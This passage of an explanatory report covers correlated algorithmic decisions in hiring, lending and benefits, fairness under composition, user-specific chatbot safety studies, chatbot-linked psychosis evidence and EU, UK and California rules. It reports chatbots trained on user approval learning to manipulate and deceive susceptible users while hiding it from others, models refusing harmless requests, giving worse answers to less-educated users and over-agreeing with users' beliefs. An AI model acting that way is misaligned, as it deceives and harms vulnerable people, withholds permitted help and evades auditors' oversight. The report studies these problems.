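Difficulty explains some of the services' shared failures. All three were more likely to fail together on images that human labelers disagreed about, although they also failed together on some images that people found easy. Shared training data or methods may explain more of the pattern, but Toups and colleagues couldn't test that because the companies disclose so little. Whatever the cause, the effect is the same for someone who needs one of the services to work.

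Human decisions can be correlated too. Toups and colleagues also compared two AI models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' successes and failures coincided even more than the models' did. But the models' shared failures varied with skin tone. On the darkest skin, both models failed on the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, while on the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists' shared failures did not differ significantly by skin tone.

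Hiring offers evidence closer to the tenant's situation. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants through online games. The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. A model for each position compares an applicant's play with that of the employer's current staff. If the model scores the applicant below 0.5, it doesn't recommend them, which usually ends the application before any person reads it.

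The models turned down every application from 10% of the people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten. On average, they turned down 41.8% of applications. If their decisions were independent, those shares would be roughly 3% and one in 6,000. This comparison is rough because some positions are harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues allowed for that and still found far more people rejected for every position they applied to than chance would produce.

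This is partly because pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for up to 330 days, so one bad session with the games can count against someone at several employers. Some employers also shared the same model, although few people applied to two of them.

Bommasani and colleagues compared these results with an earlier experiment, in which other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of invented applicants who heard back from no company matched what independent decisions would produce, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor. But the experimenters had made the invented applicants equally appealing, while real applicants differ in how well they suit a job. Some of those whom pymetrics rejected everywhere might also have been rejected by employers deciding independently.

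A simulation partly answers this objection. Bommasani and colleagues scored 939 applicants with 495 of the company's models, and even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52, so nobody in the sample was unsuitable for everything. When the simulated applicants applied more widely than they had in reality, but only to related jobs, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

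The same data also show that combining results across employers can hide harm. Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a gap small enough to pass the usual American test for hiring discrimination. But when each position was tested separately, 10.6% failed for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. A population-based assessment therefore needs the separate results as well as the total.

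Using different AI models doesn't guarantee different decisions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made the same mistakes more often, even when different companies had built them. The models are now old, but the trend suggests that better models might not make more varied errors.

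Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, almost every applicant would have got an interview somewhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, since all the firms were hiring for the same job.

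### Fair systems that are unfair together

Correlation matters even when every system treats people fairly, and systems that are each fair can still be unfair in combination. Dwork and Ilvento proved this in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) for individual fairness, a standard that requires people who are similar for the purpose of a decision to have similar chances of a good result.

Their main example is online advertising. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and an employer bids to show each of them its advertisement 80% of the time. A household goods shop bids for the same space. It bids 50% of the time for one of them, a new parent who buys a lot, and 10% of the time for the other. Each advertiser is acting fairly by its own standards. But if the shop always outbids the employer, the parent sees the job advertisement 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the time and the other person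 sees it 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time.

Dwork and Ilvento proved that for essentially any two tasks, and any rule for choosing between them, there are fair systems that become unfair when they compete. Their remedy is to pick one advertiser at random and then let only that advertiser decide. With a coin toss, both people see the job advertisement 40% of the time. This is fair, but the new parent sees the job advertisement no more often than before, and the other person sees it less.

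They also consider decisions that combine without competing. A student who applies to several colleges mainly cares whether at least one accepts her, and an offer is of little use without the money to attend. Even if each college decides fairly, the combined result may still be unfair. Similarly, the tenant needs at least one landlord to accept her and enough income to pay the rent.

Small gaps between groups can grow in the same way. Suppose each of the five systems wrongly refuses 5% of people in general but 10% of people with limited English, and an auditor accepts gaps of up to five percentage points, so every system passes. If the errors are independent, 22.6% of people in general suffer at least one wrongful refusal, compared with 41% of those with limited English, so the gap grows from five points to more than 18. The ratio between the groups falls slightly, from 2 to about 1.8, so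 an auditor who looked only at ratios would miss the widening gap.

Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately can't reliably show whether a whole system is fair or unfair. Even parts that seem unfair can sometimes combine into a fair system. To use this result, a regulator would first have to say which overall outcome should be fair, such as having somewhere to live.

### Whether a shared algorithm shuts more people out

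The correlation findings suggest a simple policy of preventing algorithmic monoculture, in which too many decision-makers use the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) recounts the argument by philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that systemic exclusion is unfair to the people it affects even if the algorithm is accurate overall.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute the idea that monoculture shuts more people out. Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs. Ten will end up without one whether the employers share an algorithm or use 90 different ones. An applicant refused by one employer can also still be hired by another that uses the same algorithm. If all the employers rank applicants in the same order, the first hires the person at the top, the next hires the runner-up, and so on.

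They also reject several ways of rescuing the objection:

- One biased algorithm is more likely than 90 biased algorithms to rank a whole group at the bottom. But people can also miss out when many algorithms rank them second, so Hedden and Raghavan see no general reason to expect more exclusion of vulnerable groups under monoculture.
- Creel cares whether an applicant gets past the screening stage to a human reader. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.
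- A shared algorithm might leave the same people jobless year after year. They answer that a decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work, and that many different algorithms could also keep producing the same result.

They even see an advantage in monoculture, because discrimination is easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in a mixture of many. Their strongest point against it is that it can make decisions worse. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that when employers all adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what any of them used before. This can happen because several independent judgments contain more information than one.

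The simulations by Kim and colleagues support part of the argument. In these simulations, each firm could hire only one person and each applicant could take only one job. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because the most favored applicants had several offers to choose from. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people who could send many applications. With a shared model, someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely when the firms chose at random.

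Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that the argument relies on a fixed number of places. If an employer hires everyone whose score is above a fixed threshold, sharing an algorithm does shut more people out. They consider a fixed threshold unrealistic for jobs, since it implies that using varied algorithms would create jobs.

It is realistic for several of the tenant's other applications. A lender can approve anyone whose score is high enough without refusing somebody else. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers, a shared score leaves 10 in every 100 good borrowers with no loan, while independent scores leave about one in 100,000. More people get loans with independent scores, which is an improvement if they can repay. Apartments fall in between. The number is fixed in a city with a housing shortage, but a landlord can leave an apartment empty for a month instead of accepting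 someone with a low score.

Public benefits differ most from the job market. Everyone who qualifies for Medicaid should get it, and Noon's wrongful refusal didn't open a place for anybody else. The state is also the only decision-maker, so every wrongful refusal already amounts to systemic exclusion. A contractor that runs benefits systems for several states doesn't increase the number of refusals each person gets, but one fault could affect people in all of those states at once. The contractor can also fix the fault in all of them, which is Hedden and Raghavan's point about detection.

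Hedden and Raghavan's answer about repeated exclusion also fits badly with the hiring evidence. An algorithm may be able to account for new qualifications, but pymetrics kept using game results for up to 330 days. The evidence doesn't refute their view on jobs themselves, because Bommasani and colleagues measured who got past the screening stage, not who ended up unemployed. Nobody seems to have followed applicants far enough to find out who did.

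In a population-based assessment, the assessor has to count the systems and also record whether the number of places is fixed, which systems can substitute for each other, and which suppliers and data they share. Shared data may matter more than shared algorithms for someone like the tenant. Five landlords with five different models will all refuse her if each model uses the same wrong eviction record. Colorado's new law lets her ask each company to correct its data, but she would gain more from a right to correct the record once, at its source, for every company that uses it.

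## Why the same chatbot answer is riskier for some users

Unlike the other four systems, the tenant's chatbot gives her answers and leaves her to decide what to do. Suppose she asks about the notice that her benefits will stop, and the chatbot tells her to appeal and live on her savings in the meantime. That is reasonable advice for a claimant with three months' savings, but the tenant has none, so she needed to hear first whether her payments could continue during the appeal.

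An average safety score can hide a case like hers. Suppose 100 people ask the same question and get the same answer, so their exposure is the same and only their vulnerability differs. A judge rates the answer for each person from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). If it scores 5 for ninety people and 3 for the other ten, the average is 4.8. If a new version of the chatbot averages 5.3 for the ninety and 1 for the ten, the overall average rises to 4.87. The developer could then report an improvement even though the answer has become highly dangerous for one person in ten.

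### One answer, three kinds of user

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether real models have this problem by asking three of the leading models at the time, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about health and personal finance. Each field had four themes, such as managing debt, buying a home, losing weight or caring for relatives. To keep the questions realistic, the researchers collected 2,700 Reddit posts, used AI models to turn them into plain questions, and picked six for each theme. One question asks how to tell whether drinking has become a problem when it feels normal. None of the 48 questions includes information about the person asking.

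The researchers then recruited people with postgraduate degrees who reported professional experience in health care or financial advice. They invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability and described each with 14 facts, including income, debt, savings, education, health and social network. The highly vulnerable clients had several problems that compounded one another. The final set had three clients for each combination of theme and vulnerability level.

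Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, judged every answer twice, once with only the question and once with a client's profile as well. Each time it rated how likely the advice was to cause harm, how severe the harm would be, and how well the answer guarded against it. It then combined the three ratings into an overall score from 1 to 7.

The judge rated the same answers each time, and only the person receiving them changed. Without a profile, it scored the answers about 5, or safe. For clients with low vulnerability, it scored them 5 to 6. For medium vulnerability, the financial answers scored about the same as before, but the health answers fell to about 4. For highly vulnerable clients, the score was 3, or somewhat unsafe, for all three models in both fields.

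The main weakness is that nobody checked the judge's scores against those of human experts. Kempermann and colleagues refined the judge's instructions by reading its reasoning on trial examples. They say a proper check would require doctors and financial advisers, extensively trained to rate consistently. They trust the direction of the result more than the exact numbers.

Another reason to doubt the numbers is that the judge's instructions allow it to score an answer one point lower than its usual rules suggest when the user is highly vulnerable, and one point higher when the user has strong resources. This could account for up to half of the two-point fall and all of the rise for clients with low vulnerability. The other point of the fall has to come from the judge's own assessment of the advice.

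### Why telling the chatbot more didn't close the gap

People often mention their circumstances when they ask for advice, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the questions included one, three or five facts about the client. They chose the facts in two ways. Professionals ranked the facts by how much each mattered for safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users per theme ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

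The extra facts helped highly vulnerable clients most, raising their score from 3 to almost 4. But scores with and without the full profile still differed by about one point. The choice of ranking made no significant difference, because the two lists shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts for health questions and 3.75 for finance. Teaching users which facts to mention would therefore probably not help much.

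The five facts leave out nine others that the judge could see, which may explain part of the remaining gap. The judge's instructions may also explain part of it, since the gap is about as large as the adjustment they allow. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also covered only single questions, whereas a chatbot in a real conversation can ask for the information it needs. Most of the child safety experts interviewed for *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) wanted chatbots to do this before answering young people in vulnerable situations.

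A third explanation is that models have the relevant facts but don't use them. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In et al., 2025) tested this with U-SafeBench, a set of requests that are harmless from most people but risky from a person with a particular medical condition or criminal record. For example, a user with alcohol use disorder asks a shopping assistant to buy beer. The model always has the user's profile, and it passes only if it refuses.

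The 18 models refused an average of 18.6% of the risky requests. They did worst on requests that threatened the user's physical health, refusing 10.3%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8% overall. When In and colleagues first asked it to list what it should avoid for the particular user, that figure rose to 83.5%, so it had the relevant information but often didn't use it. The same step helped most other models less and made a few worse.

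Counting only refusals as safe is a crude measure, because a careful answer with a good warning counts as a failure. It also rewards models that refuse too much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 30% of the requests that In and colleagues considered harmless. Some test cases are also debatable. In one, telling a convicted arsonist how to start a fire quickly counts as unsafe, although the person could want to light a campfire.

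The models in U-SafeBench date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models, so 18.6% is a poor guide to current products. Newer models score far higher on general safety tests. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 got the maximum score on *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which also rewards refusal. But that benchmark measures whether a model rejects requests that are dangerous from anyone, not whether it would notice that ordinary advice is wrong for the tenant.

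*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), a newer study of user-specific safety, tested eight models that work with images as well as text and found that giving them a user's background substantially improved their scores on all five measures of safety. Without it, the models fell back on stock advice such as consulting a professional. The gain is much larger than the one Kempermann and colleagues found, probably in part because one of the five measures is personalization, and an answer can't do well on that without knowledge of the user. Even with the background, the strongest models rarely scored 5 on any measure.

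More context can also make a model less safe. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) describes how personal details stored in a chatbot's memory can lead it to treat a harmful request as legitimate. For instance, a chatbot that remembers a user is a nurse might be less cautious when she asks about a lethal dose.

### What happens in real conversations

All of these experiments used invented users. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the method from *Safe for Whom?* to real users. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories from December 2022 to February 2026, which included 15,555 conversations about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored the answers. Each conversation got the score of its worst answer, and a score of 3 or less counted as high-risk.

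Most of the advice was fine. The median score was 6, and between 21% and 26% of conversations in each country were high-risk. But more than half of the users in every country had at least one high-risk conversation.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella then built profiles of users from what they had revealed in earlier conversations, such as a chronic illness or money problems. They could do this for 5,657 conversations by 427 people, and the judge scored those conversations again using the profiles.

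| Country | Conversations scored both ways | High-risk without the profile | High-risk with the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,834 | 29.3% | 44.4% |
| Brazil | 2,772 | 26.1% | 42.7% |
| Nigeria | 566 | 38.3% | 51.8% |
| Pakistan | 485 | 36.5% | 51.1% |

In all four countries, about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe became high-risk once the judge saw the user's profile. Between 6% and 10% of the high-risk ones were no longer rated high-risk. Fitness advice changed most, with the high-risk share rising by 26 to 30 percentage points. Fasting or lifting heavy weights is usually fine for a healthy adult, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder or recent surgery.

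Without the profiles, age made little difference to the risk, but with them, conversations by users aged 36 or over were 1.46 times as likely to become high-risk as those by users aged 18 to 25. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella attribute the difference to what older users had disclosed, including more chronic conditions and medication, rather than to ChatGPT treating them differently.

Sometimes a chatbot's answer puts someone other than the user at risk. In Nigeria, 11% of health conversations by women were about a dependent, compared with 1% of those by men. In one conversation in the data, ChatGPT advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for a baby who had been exposed to the disease. An assessment that looked only at users would miss risks to dependents like this baby.

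These results have some of the same weaknesses as the earlier study's. The judge's instructions contain the same one-point adjustment for vulnerability, and no clinician checked the scores. One of the researchers did read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each. In 56, ChatGPT should have referred the user to a professional or to urgent care, and 61 contained incorrect or harmful advice. But nobody knows whether the users followed the advice or came to harm. The participants were online crowdworkers, so the figures don't describe whole countries.

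Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 AI judges and found that they mostly kept to their own idea of what is unsafe even when the instructions defined it differently. They did use new information when they had no strong prior view, such as an explanation of an unfamiliar slang word. A judge might therefore take account of a user's illness but still apply its own standard of acceptable risk instead of the written one. Two judges from different companies gave results in the same direction, which makes it less likely that the gap is specific to one model.

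The high-risk share of these conversations rose with newer versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, in all four countries. It fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria. The rise may be partly an effect of the scoring. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models sustain longer conversations, and a longer conversation has more chances to contain one bad answer. Their data end in February 2026, before OpenAI released its more recent models.

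### Chatbots that treat people differently

A chatbot that gives everyone the same answer can be riskier for some people, but training can also teach a chatbot to behave worse toward them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn approval from simulated users. When only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. More safety training, or a second AI model to filter out bad answers, worked in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

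Ordinary checks could easily miss such behavior. If 2% of users are susceptible, an auditor who reads 20 randomly chosen conversations has about a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing none of theirs. The average approval score would still look excellent, because the manipulated users approve too. The experiment shows that the incentive exists whenever a developer trains a model on users' approval, but it used simulated people, so it doesn't establish that any commercial chatbot does this.

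Models can also give some groups worse answers without any such incentive. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on factual questions with short user biographies added. The models tended to answer less accurately, or refuse more often, when the user had less education or weaker English, or came from outside the United States. The tenant could therefore get a worse answer and also have less money to absorb the mistake. All three models are now old, and the donated ChatGPT histories can't show whether the problem has persisted, because they record age and gender but not education.

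Mental illness can also change how chatbots respond. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) compared simulated users with various mental illnesses to healthy adults who approached the chatbots for the same kinds of reasons. The chatbots behaved in more concerning ways toward the users with mental illness. The risk depended on the combination of condition and request, much as stressors interact in environmental health. Simulated users with obsessive-compulsive disorder generally got better responses than others, except when they sought to depend on the chatbot or planned something risky.

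The product also matters. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with the companion chatbots Character.AI and Replika. When users revealed distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 and 30 percentage points more likely than the companion chatbots to offer practical help. But it also agreed with users far more often when they stated a belief than at other times, which could harm someone with delusions.

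Chatbot versions designed for a vulnerable group aren't necessarily safe for it. In *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, Bonifacic (2026) reports that the American nonprofit Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas. Many tests still leave out who the user is. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examined how chatbots available in September 2026 responded when a simulated user with suicidal thoughts refused a referral. The user had no age, history or circumstances and refused in the same words every time. This makes the chatbots easy to compare but can't show which users they fail.

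### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap.

ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users around that time, so 0.07% is about half a million people and 0.15% is more than a million. A test with 1,000 randomly chosen users would include only one or two who showed signs of suicidal planning. A developer has to look for these users specifically to learn anything about them, as OpenAI did with a set of difficult conversations. GPT-5's rate of acceptable responses in mental health emergencies rose from 27% in August 2025 to 92% in October, according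 to OpenAI's own automated scoring.

Clinicians who compared the October version with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses, and they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A model can get better at recognizing a crisis while still giving unsuitable advice about diet or medication, so these results can be consistent with the finding that newer versions gave riskier health advice.

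The estimates of how many users are in crisis are uncertain. OpenAI warns that they may change materially, because any system that detects rare events will also flag some people by mistake. If the true share of users with signs of psychosis or mania were 0.05%, and the system wrongly flagged another 0.02%, the estimate would still be 0.07%. OpenAI also published no breakdown by age, income or diagnosis, so the figures don't show which groups have these signs most often.

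Hospital records contain more detail but far fewer cases. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. According to the notes, chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28 patients (0.013%). Nineteen of the 28 were men, 21 were white, and the median age was 27.5.

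Those numbers can't show which groups are most at risk, because the hospital doesn't know how many of its patients in each group use chatbots. The comparison with other patients is more informative. Of the 28, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 18% of the patients with psychotic disorders who had used AI harmlessly. Most of the 28 had already had some psychiatric treatment. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, and to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

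A Danish review of psychiatric notes identified 38 patients with harm linked to chatbot use, most often delusions, suicidal thoughts and self-harm. PsyPost reports that the review covered nearly 54,000 patients, so the share was about 0.07%, five times the share at Vanderbilt. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the Danish review counted more kinds of harm. Both probably miss many cases, since chatbot use gets into the notes only if the patient brings it up or a clinician asks.

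*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, to AI incident reports in public databases, and finds that political and physical harms are the most concentrated. But its measure shows how far incidents cluster at certain levels of severity, not whether the same people suffer most of them.

### Did the chatbot cause it?

Young adults use chatbots heavily and are also the people most likely to develop psychosis. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* cites data from the research organization RAND showing that 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21, the peak years for the onset of psychosis, use generative AI for mental health advice. If chatbots had no effect on psychosis, roughly 22% of those who became psychotic at that age would still have used them for such advice. A patient's chatbot use before an episode is therefore weak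 evidence that the chatbot contributed.

Psychosis may also increase chatbot use, since someone in its early stages may sleep less, withdraw from friends and so spend more time with a chatbot. Clinicians may also question new patients more thoroughly and so hear about their chatbot use more often, which is another possible explanation for the share of first episodes at Vanderbilt.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, concludes that current evidence can suggest how chatbots might reinforce delusions but can't establish that they cause or worsen psychosis. One plausible mechanism is that a chatbot that agrees too readily may repeatedly confirm a false belief. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift toward delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. If the risk builds up that way, rating single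 answers would underestimate it.

Following the same people over time would give better evidence. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. The comparison could show whether symptoms or heavy chatbot use came first, but not what would have happened to the same patients without a chatbot.

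### What vulnerable users gain

Some of the people most exposed to harm from chatbots also have the most to gain, because they have few other sources of help. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites surveys in which 24% to 48.7% of users had used language models for mental health. It also notes that the first systematic reviews found potential for chatbots as clinical tools.

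Chatbots can also make support available to people who struggle with English. *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool* (2026) reports on migrant workers who tried a chatbot called Sophia. Four of them, more than half, could communicate effectively despite limited English. They typed short, ungrammatical messages and still found the replies relevant and supportive, though one participant had trouble with some of the English words Sophia used. The sample is tiny and the finding relies on the workers' impressions, but it should be weighed against the evidence that models serve such users worse.

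Chatbots don't always affect vulnerable users more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) split its chatbot users into a more vulnerable and a less vulnerable half, based on loneliness, self-esteem, mental health conditions and similar measures. The more vulnerable half reported no greater effects on their social lives after one, two or three weeks. An average over three weeks could still miss a rare crisis, so this result doesn't rule out serious harm to a few people.

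None of the safety scores compares a chatbot's advice with what the person would have done without it. A mediocre answer about chest pain may be worse than a phone call to the clinic for someone with a family doctor. For someone a day's travel from the nearest doctor, the same answer may be better than nothing, or it may delay a journey that would have saved their life. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that a missing referral does the most harm where clinicians are hard to reach, but correct advice is also most valuable there.

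Making chatbots more cautious may not protect vulnerable users. A chatbot that refused to discuss benefits with anyone at risk of eviction could do well on a test that rewards refusals, but a tenant would then have to find a legal aid office with time to see her before her benefit payments stopped.

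## Rules that depend on who the users are

Some laws impose duties on a service because of who uses it, whereas the EU AI Act relies on a list of uses. The European Union has special rules for services with very large numbers of users, the United Kingdom for services that children are likely to use, and California for chatbot users the operator knows are minors. Assessments under all three still cover one service at a time. Canada and the Council of Europe also have assessment methods that take account of who an AI system affects.

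### Forty-five million users

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which is 10% of the EU's population according to the European Board for Digital Services (2026), a group of the national regulators.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March. That is three and a half times the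 threshold for designation. OpenAI could be fined up to 6% of its global revenue if it breaks the rules, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

The provider's main duty, under Article 34 of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), is to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The full list of these risks, in Prighter's *Risk assessment* (2025), includes effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being. The provider has to consider how severe and probable each risk is, and whether it differs by region or language. If ChatGPT gave worse health advice in Bulgarian than in English, OpenAI would have to consider that.

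Under the DSA's preamble, providers should also test their assumptions with the groups most affected and, where appropriate, involve their representatives. A preamble creates no duty of its own, so a company could skip this consultation and still argue that it had complied. The European Board for Digital Services lists the effect of chatbots on minors' mental well-being among its concerns, but it declines to call any of the safeguards it describes good practice.

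It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, the 159 million are only the people who use its search function, and many conversations never involve a web search. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not for its private messages, so it could treat search and chat differently too. If the low-income tenant lived in the EU and asked ChatGPT about her benefits notice, and the chatbot answered without searching the web, OpenAI might not have to include that answer in its risk assessment. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case that it would, because Article 34 also covers a service's "related systems".

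The designation could also improve the evidence, because researchers vetted by regulators can request data from a designated service to study systemic risks. OpenAI's own data might give them a much larger and more representative sample than donated ChatGPT histories do.

A threshold based on the number of users will miss a small service whose users are unusually vulnerable. In late 2025 a companion chatbot run by Novi had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026). Even if all of them had lived in the EU, the chatbot would have had only a seventh of the users needed to trigger a systemic risk assessment.

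### Services that children are likely to use

The UK's Online Safety Act covers search services and services on which users can encounter one another's content, whatever their size. According to the *Children's access assessment tool* from Ofcom, which enforces the Act, providers must check whether a significant number of children use their service or whether it is likely to attract them. A service can meet this test without targeting children, but its provider can take parts of it out of scope by using highly effective age checks.

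A provider must carry out a children's risk assessment if children are likely to use its service. The *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) requires the assessment to cover the user base, including the number of children in different age groups. Under Ofcom's *Children’s Risk Assessment Guidance and Children’s Risk Profiles* (2025), the provider assigns a risk level (negligible, low, medium or high) to each of 12 kinds of content listed in the Act, such as pornography, bullying and encouragement of suicide. The provider also rates content that promotes depression or shames people's bodies, which Ofcom has added, and any other harmful kind it finds.

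Ofcom divides children into five age groups and explains how the risks differ between them. For example, mental health problems start more often at 13 to 15 than at other ages, so content about self-harm may do more damage then. Providers must also consider their users' sex, disabilities, ethnicity and mental health. Ofcom found that children with several protected characteristics and existing mental health conditions were more likely to suffer harm.

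The number of children affects the risk level but doesn't settle it. More than a million child users a month points toward high risk, and 100,000 to a million toward medium. But Ofcom tells providers that content with a severe impact can be high-risk even if it affects few children, for instance because those children are in a vulnerable group. A forum with 5,000 child users, many of them recovering from eating disorders, could therefore be high-risk for content about extreme dieting, even though a rule based only on reach would rate it low-risk.

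Ofcom's definition of harm includes cumulative harm, which arises when a child encounters the same kind of content repeatedly or several kinds in combination. Nothing in the EU AI Act comes as close to environmental regulators' idea of a combined burden. But each service is assessed separately, so if a girl watches dieting videos on one app and asks a chatbot on another how long she can fast, neither provider has to consider both.

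If a service has many users and the provider doesn't know their ages, Ofcom also expects it to assume that many are children, possibly young ones. If the evidence on a risk is inconclusive, the provider should choose the higher risk level. A company therefore gains little by not knowing who its users are, which is an advantage over rules that apply only when it does know.

### The gap for chatbots

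Many chatbots fall outside the Act. According to RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026), it covers them only if they let users interact with each other, search the internet or produce pornographic material. This limited Ofcom's response when people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualized images. Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X, where users could share the images, but the separate Grok service was largely outside its powers. Ofcom (2026) was able to investigate Novi in January 2026 because the rules on pornography require age checks.

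Children are more likely than adults to use chatbots. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two thirds of UK adults use them, and that some children and adults turn to them for companionship. The UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) acknowledges that two chatbots with similar risks can have different protections. Parliament gave ministers the power to close this gap in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and a consultation on how to use it runs until January 26, 2027. But the proposals concern illegal content, and would not necessarily require a standalone chatbot's provider to assess legal content that is harmful to children, such as much advice about fasting.

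The UK is also planning rules that depend only on a user's age. The UK government's *Fact sheet* (2026) says the government will ban social media for under-16s from spring 2027, and block livestreaming and contact from strangers for them on other services, such as games. In June, Stanciuc's *UK under-16s social media rules to reach into gaming and AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the restrictions were expected to extend to chatbots. A ban is simpler than a risk assessment, but it treats a lonely 15-year-old the same as a thriving one and stops protecting both when they turn 16.

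### California's companion chatbot law

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Some of its duties protect all users. For example, operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service.

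Other duties apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must then tell the user that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The word "knows" weakens the law, because an operator that never looks into its users' ages will know of few minors. The law protects privacy better than Ofcom's approach, since nobody has to prove their age, but it gives the most protection to children who give their real age.

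New York's law on AI companions covers every user, so operators don't need to know who is vulnerable. Since November 2025, it has required them to remind all users, at least every three hours of continued use, that they are not talking to a human. An adult who doesn't need the reminder loses a few seconds. This approach works only for safeguards that place little burden on users who don't need them, so a ban on romantic role-play for everyone would be much harder to justify.

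### Two methods for assessing who is affected

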